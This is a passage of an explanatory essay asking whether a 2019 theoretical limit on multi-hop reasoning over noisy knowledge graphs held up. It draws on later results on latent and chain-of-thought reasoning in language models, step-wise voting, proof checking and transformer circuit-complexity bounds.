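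The size of the hidden structure also matters. Addario-Berry and colleagues hid a tree that connects every node and adjusted the number of random links so that the total number of links did not reveal the tree. Efficient tests detect the tree when the chance of a random link is far below 1/√n, and no test does better than guessing when it is far above. For a million nodes, 1/√n corresponds to about 1,000 random links per node, roughly 70 times the noise in the one-word example. But detecting that relations exist somewhere in a graph is much easier than deciding whether they connect two particular concepts.

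Density, the number of links per node in the hidden structure, best explains the effect of redundancy. In *Detecting Arbitrary Planted Subgraphs in Random Graphs*, Elimelech and Huleihel (2025) studied hidden structures of any shape. They found that when the chances of a link stay fixed as the graph grows, the limit of detection depends on only three properties: the structure's number of links, the largest number of links at any node, and the density of its densest part.

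Their exact formula does not cover false links as rare as those in Theorem 3, but density still matters there. A pattern with v nodes and e links appears by chance about nᵛqᵉ times. When q is close to 1/n, this number is tiny if the pattern has many more links than nodes. A plain path has one link fewer than nodes, so it easily appears by chance. With three words per meaning, a chain of 14 hops becomes a band of 45 words with about 158 links, or 3.5 per word, and false links almost never form such a band.

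## The paper's advice and what happened afterwards

Khashabi and colleagues concluded from their theorems that work on "very long" multi-hop reasoning was unlikely to succeed "unless some fundamental building blocks are altered". They advised researchers to look for richer representations of language, which would let a program answer a question in a few hops.

Richer representations tie words more closely to meanings. Researchers were already linking phrases to Wikipedia entries, translating sentences into rules that a computer can execute, and using word vectors that change with context, such as those of Google's language model BERT. In the paper's model, these methods lower the rates of false links and missed synonyms.

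Khashabi and colleagues also suggested completing knowledge bases in advance by working out missing facts and storing them. If a program has already stored the fact that metal spoons conduct heat, the question about spoons takes one hop instead of two. But completion can multiply errors. Adding a link for every two-hop path halves the number of hops, but one false link between two concepts with four relations each produces eight more false links. Completion therefore helps only if the program filters the new facts, which it has more time to do when working in advance.

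### How others used the paper

Khot and Sabharwal kept to two hops in their own dataset, *QASC* (Khot, Clark and colleagues, 2020), which has 9,980 multiple-choice science questions that each require exactly two facts. For example, uneven heating of air produces wind, and people use wind to produce electricity, so uneven heating of air can be a source of electricity. The team chose two hops to avoid semantic drift, citing the 2019 paper and Fried and colleagues. Two-hop questions were still hard for programs at the time, and the best program scored 20 percentage points below the human baseline of 93%.

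*A Survey on Explainability in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Thayaparan, Valentino and Freitas, 2020) cites the same two papers for a correlation between the number of hops and semantic drift. The two citations give less support than they seem to, because Khashabi and colleagues took the observation from Fried and others, and their own experiment, which used artificial errors, added no new evidence about real text.

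### Hops without written reasoning

Large language models have since replaced most programs that follow links in an explicit graph. These models can answer a question immediately or first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. The number of reasoning steps they can manage differs greatly between the two methods.

In January 2026, Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* tested how well models immediately answer questions about facts they already know. One two-hop question is who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of technetium. The model has to recall that the number is 43 and then recall the 1943 winner, without writing any intermediate steps. Greenblatt designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would be right less than 5% of the time.

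| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 60% | 34% |

With four hops, every model scored at or near chance. The figures for Claude and Gemini come from prompts that added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question. This filler allowed extra computation but contained no useful information. Without it, Gemini's scores fell to 46% and 18%. Gemini's figures are also less certain than the others, because Greenblatt had to work around its reasoning, which users cannot switch off.

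If every hop had the same chance of success, 60% at two hops would imply about 46% at three and 36% at four. Gemini did much worse. This suggests that the models run out of capacity for further steps, rather than just making errors at a steady rate, although the longer questions may also have used harder facts.

Recalling the facts is a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the necessary facts in the prompt and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions.

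Smaller models can fail even when their input contains the facts they need. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to follow one link in its input and then retrieve a birth year. Guessing succeeds a third of the time, and most models did little better. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text, reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage.

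Training matters as well as size. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models combine two facts reliably when the second hop resembles those in their training, but fail when it does not, even if they know both facts. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that better pretraining and some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps. Greenblatt's figures therefore probably understate what the newest models can do.

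### Written steps

Models can follow much longer chains of steps when they write the steps out. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many five-letter words, and a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. The models already had the knowledge in the dictionary and the plan in the list, so they only had to carry out the plan.

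Even models as large as DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reach 80% accuracy on more than six words when they had to answer immediately. With written reasoning, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

Small gains in reliability have large effects on such tasks. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. An 80% success rate over six steps requires an error rate of about one in 27 per step, while the same success rate over 2,176 steps requires about one in 9,750.

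In practice, however, errors were not independent. In another test, models had to give a new total after each word without written reasoning. At a steady 99% accuracy per step, a model's chance of a perfect record would fall below half only after 69 words, but for Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, it did so in fewer than 15. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation, models made more mistakes later. This did not happen to Qwen3 models that reasoned in writing before each answer.

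Adding up numbers is not multi-hop reasoning in the 2019 paper's sense, because no lookup depends on the result of an earlier one. The dictionary also contained no false entries. An older experiment is closer to the paper's subject. In *Large Language Models Still Face Challenges in Multi-Hop Reasoning with External Knowledge*, Zhang (2024) tested a version of GPT-3.5 on science questions from a collection whose explanations run from one to 17 steps, and had it write out its reasoning. It answered 77% correctly when all the facts in the prompt were relevant, 68% when half were, and 59% when a fifth were. It often chose irrelevant facts because they shared words with the question, much as Jansen's blind search did. The model is several generations old and each test had only 100 questions, so these results don't show how well current systems would do.

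### Context, voting and checking

The 2019 model has one large graph with the same error rates for every question. A current language model often works from a few pages of relevant text, which leaves far fewer places where a false link can occur. In the earlier example with 14 false links per word, a language model that reads only passages containing 300 of the million concepts would encounter about two false links in total. That is less than a thousandth of Theorem 3's threshold for a graph of this size.

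Context should also lower the false-link rate, since "bat" in a passage about cricket means the kind used to hit a ball. But a person or system still has to find the right passages, and Zhang's results show that including the wrong ones does harm.

Voting makes use of redundancy. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied it to the Towers of Hanoi, where a player moves disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, they made a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, giving it the overall strategy and the current position. The system sampled answers until one was three votes ahead of every other, then passed the new position to the next call. It completed the puzzle without error.

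If the right answer has probability p and competes with one wrong answer, it gets k votes ahead first with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If the model makes one error in a thousand moves, its chance of completing the puzzle without voting is about 1 in 10⁴⁵⁶. If a move must lead by three votes to be chosen, the wrong move wins about once in a billion times, and the whole solution is correct 99.9% of the time. The necessary lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step.

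Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting helped very little, but they did not vote on each step. If a model makes one error in a thousand steps, fewer than one in 20,000 of its attempts at a 10,000-step chain will be error-free. A vote among complete answers then rarely includes a correct one.

Voting also requires errors to be reasonably independent. Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than independence would predict. They reduced the problem by discarding answers that were too long or in the wrong format, though one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

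Asking a model the same question several times and taking a vote provides a different kind of redundancy from having several words for each meaning. Several statements of a fact can expose a false one, as in the calculation that recovered a chain of 14 hops. Voting corrects only the model's random errors. If the model learned a wrong fact from its training text, it is likely to repeat that fact in every vote.

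Checking stops an error before the next step can build on it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

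The number of lines of Lean is a poor measure of the number of hops. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed a version with only 76,000 lines. Either version is still a very long chain by the standards of 2019. Its length did not make it unreliable, because Lean accepts only steps that follow from earlier ones, however many wrong attempts Claude makes.

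A program in the 2019 model has no such checker, and neither does most reasoning about the world. Lean can confirm that a conclusion follows from its premises, but finding out whether a particular spoon is made of metal requires examining the spoon.

### Did the prediction fail?

There is a good case that it did. Khashabi and colleagues meant their analysis to cover neural networks too. Today's language models learned from ordinary text, with its gaps and errors, and can carry out written chains of reasoning far longer than three hops. The advice to keep the number of hops small has also held up poorly, since much of the progress came from taking more and smaller steps. Meyerson and colleagues, for example, succeeded by dividing their task as finely as possible.

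The argument in the paper's favor is that later models fall under the exception it made. A model that reads words in context, votes on each step or submits its work to a proof checker has different building blocks from the programs of the 2010s. Khashabi and colleagues had asked for better representations, and researchers built them. The longest chains of reasoning were also free of the noise that the theorems are about. Every entry in Sinha's dictionary was correct, the rules of the Towers of Hanoi are unambiguous, and each term in a Lean proof has one definition.

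But the clause makes the prediction hard to test, because Khashabi and colleagues did not specify which building blocks had to change or by how much. Almost any success could count as meeting the condition. A fair test would need long chains of reasoning through noisy text, but the experiments above with thousands of steps all used clean information. The stronger claim, that no method could overcome such noise, was already unsound for text with enough redundancy.

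### The limit in Sabharwal's later work

Sabharwal returned to graph connectivity in work with the computer scientist William Merrill, but there the program receives the graph without errors. The difficulty is that a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, can do only a limited amount of sequential computation before it answers.

A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Within each layer, it processes all parts of the input in parallel, which makes training fast but limits how many steps it can perform in sequence. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute everything such a transformer can, provided the precision of the transformer's numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length. These circuits have a fixed number of layers and can count, for example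 to test whether at least half of their inputs are 1.

Connectivity in an undirected graph is among the hardest problems in L, the class of problems a computer can solve with a logarithmic amount of memory. A transformer of fixed depth can therefore solve it for graphs of every size only if TC⁰ and L are the same class, and complexity theorists generally assume they are not. The result applies when paths can grow with the graph. If the number of hops is fixed, a transformer with enough layers can follow them one at a time.

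Written steps remove this limit because the model can use what it has already written as input. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a logarithmic number of written steps adds little. With a polynomial number of steps and a small change to the standard design, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. Connectivity is one of these problems, since a program can list the concepts it has reached and keep adding their neighbours.

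Extra layers can also help. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can determine whether two nodes in a graph are connected if its depth grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes. Each round of layers doubles the length of the paths it can recognise, so four rounds are enough for a chain of 14 hops, and 20 for any path in a graph of a million nodes. Their construction also needs about n³ blank tokens as working space for a graph of n nodes, or a million tokens for 100 nodes, so it doesn't show how a practical system would work.

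Blank tokens alone do not have the same effect, because they add parallel computation but not sequential depth. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a fixed-depth transformer with any polynomial number of blank tokens stays within TC⁰. This fits Greenblatt's finding that filler raised Gemini's scores at two and three hops but the model still could not manage four, though the theorem concerns growing inputs and cannot be used to predict a limit at four.

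The theorem does not explain the six-word limit that Sinha and colleagues found either. TC⁰ circuits can add a long list of numbers, so a fixed-depth transformer could in principle do the task in a single pass, but the models had not learned to do so.

Running the same layers several times gives a model more depth without more parameters. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* proposes such a looped design as a remedy for failures at two hops. In *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (September 2026), Raschka discussed rumours that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses one.

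Neither limit implies the other. With one word per meaning and 14 false links per word, the text may not contain enough information to show whether a long chain exists, and a deeper model or more written reasoning would not supply it. A graph without errors contains all the information, and an ordinary search program finds the path easily, but a fixed-depth transformer that must answer immediately may not. The 2019 paper is a precursor of the later work in that both use connectivity as a simple model of multi-step reasoning, but its proofs rely on random graphs and the later ones on circuit complexity.

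A program that reads noisy text can run into both limits. To recover the chain of 14 hops, it had to count the links between groups of synonyms and then search for a path. Counting takes little depth, so a fixed-depth transformer could do it for the whole graph in parallel. The search gets harder for it as paths get longer. Writing out intermediate steps would help with the search, but if the text has too few copies of each fact to count, only more text would help.
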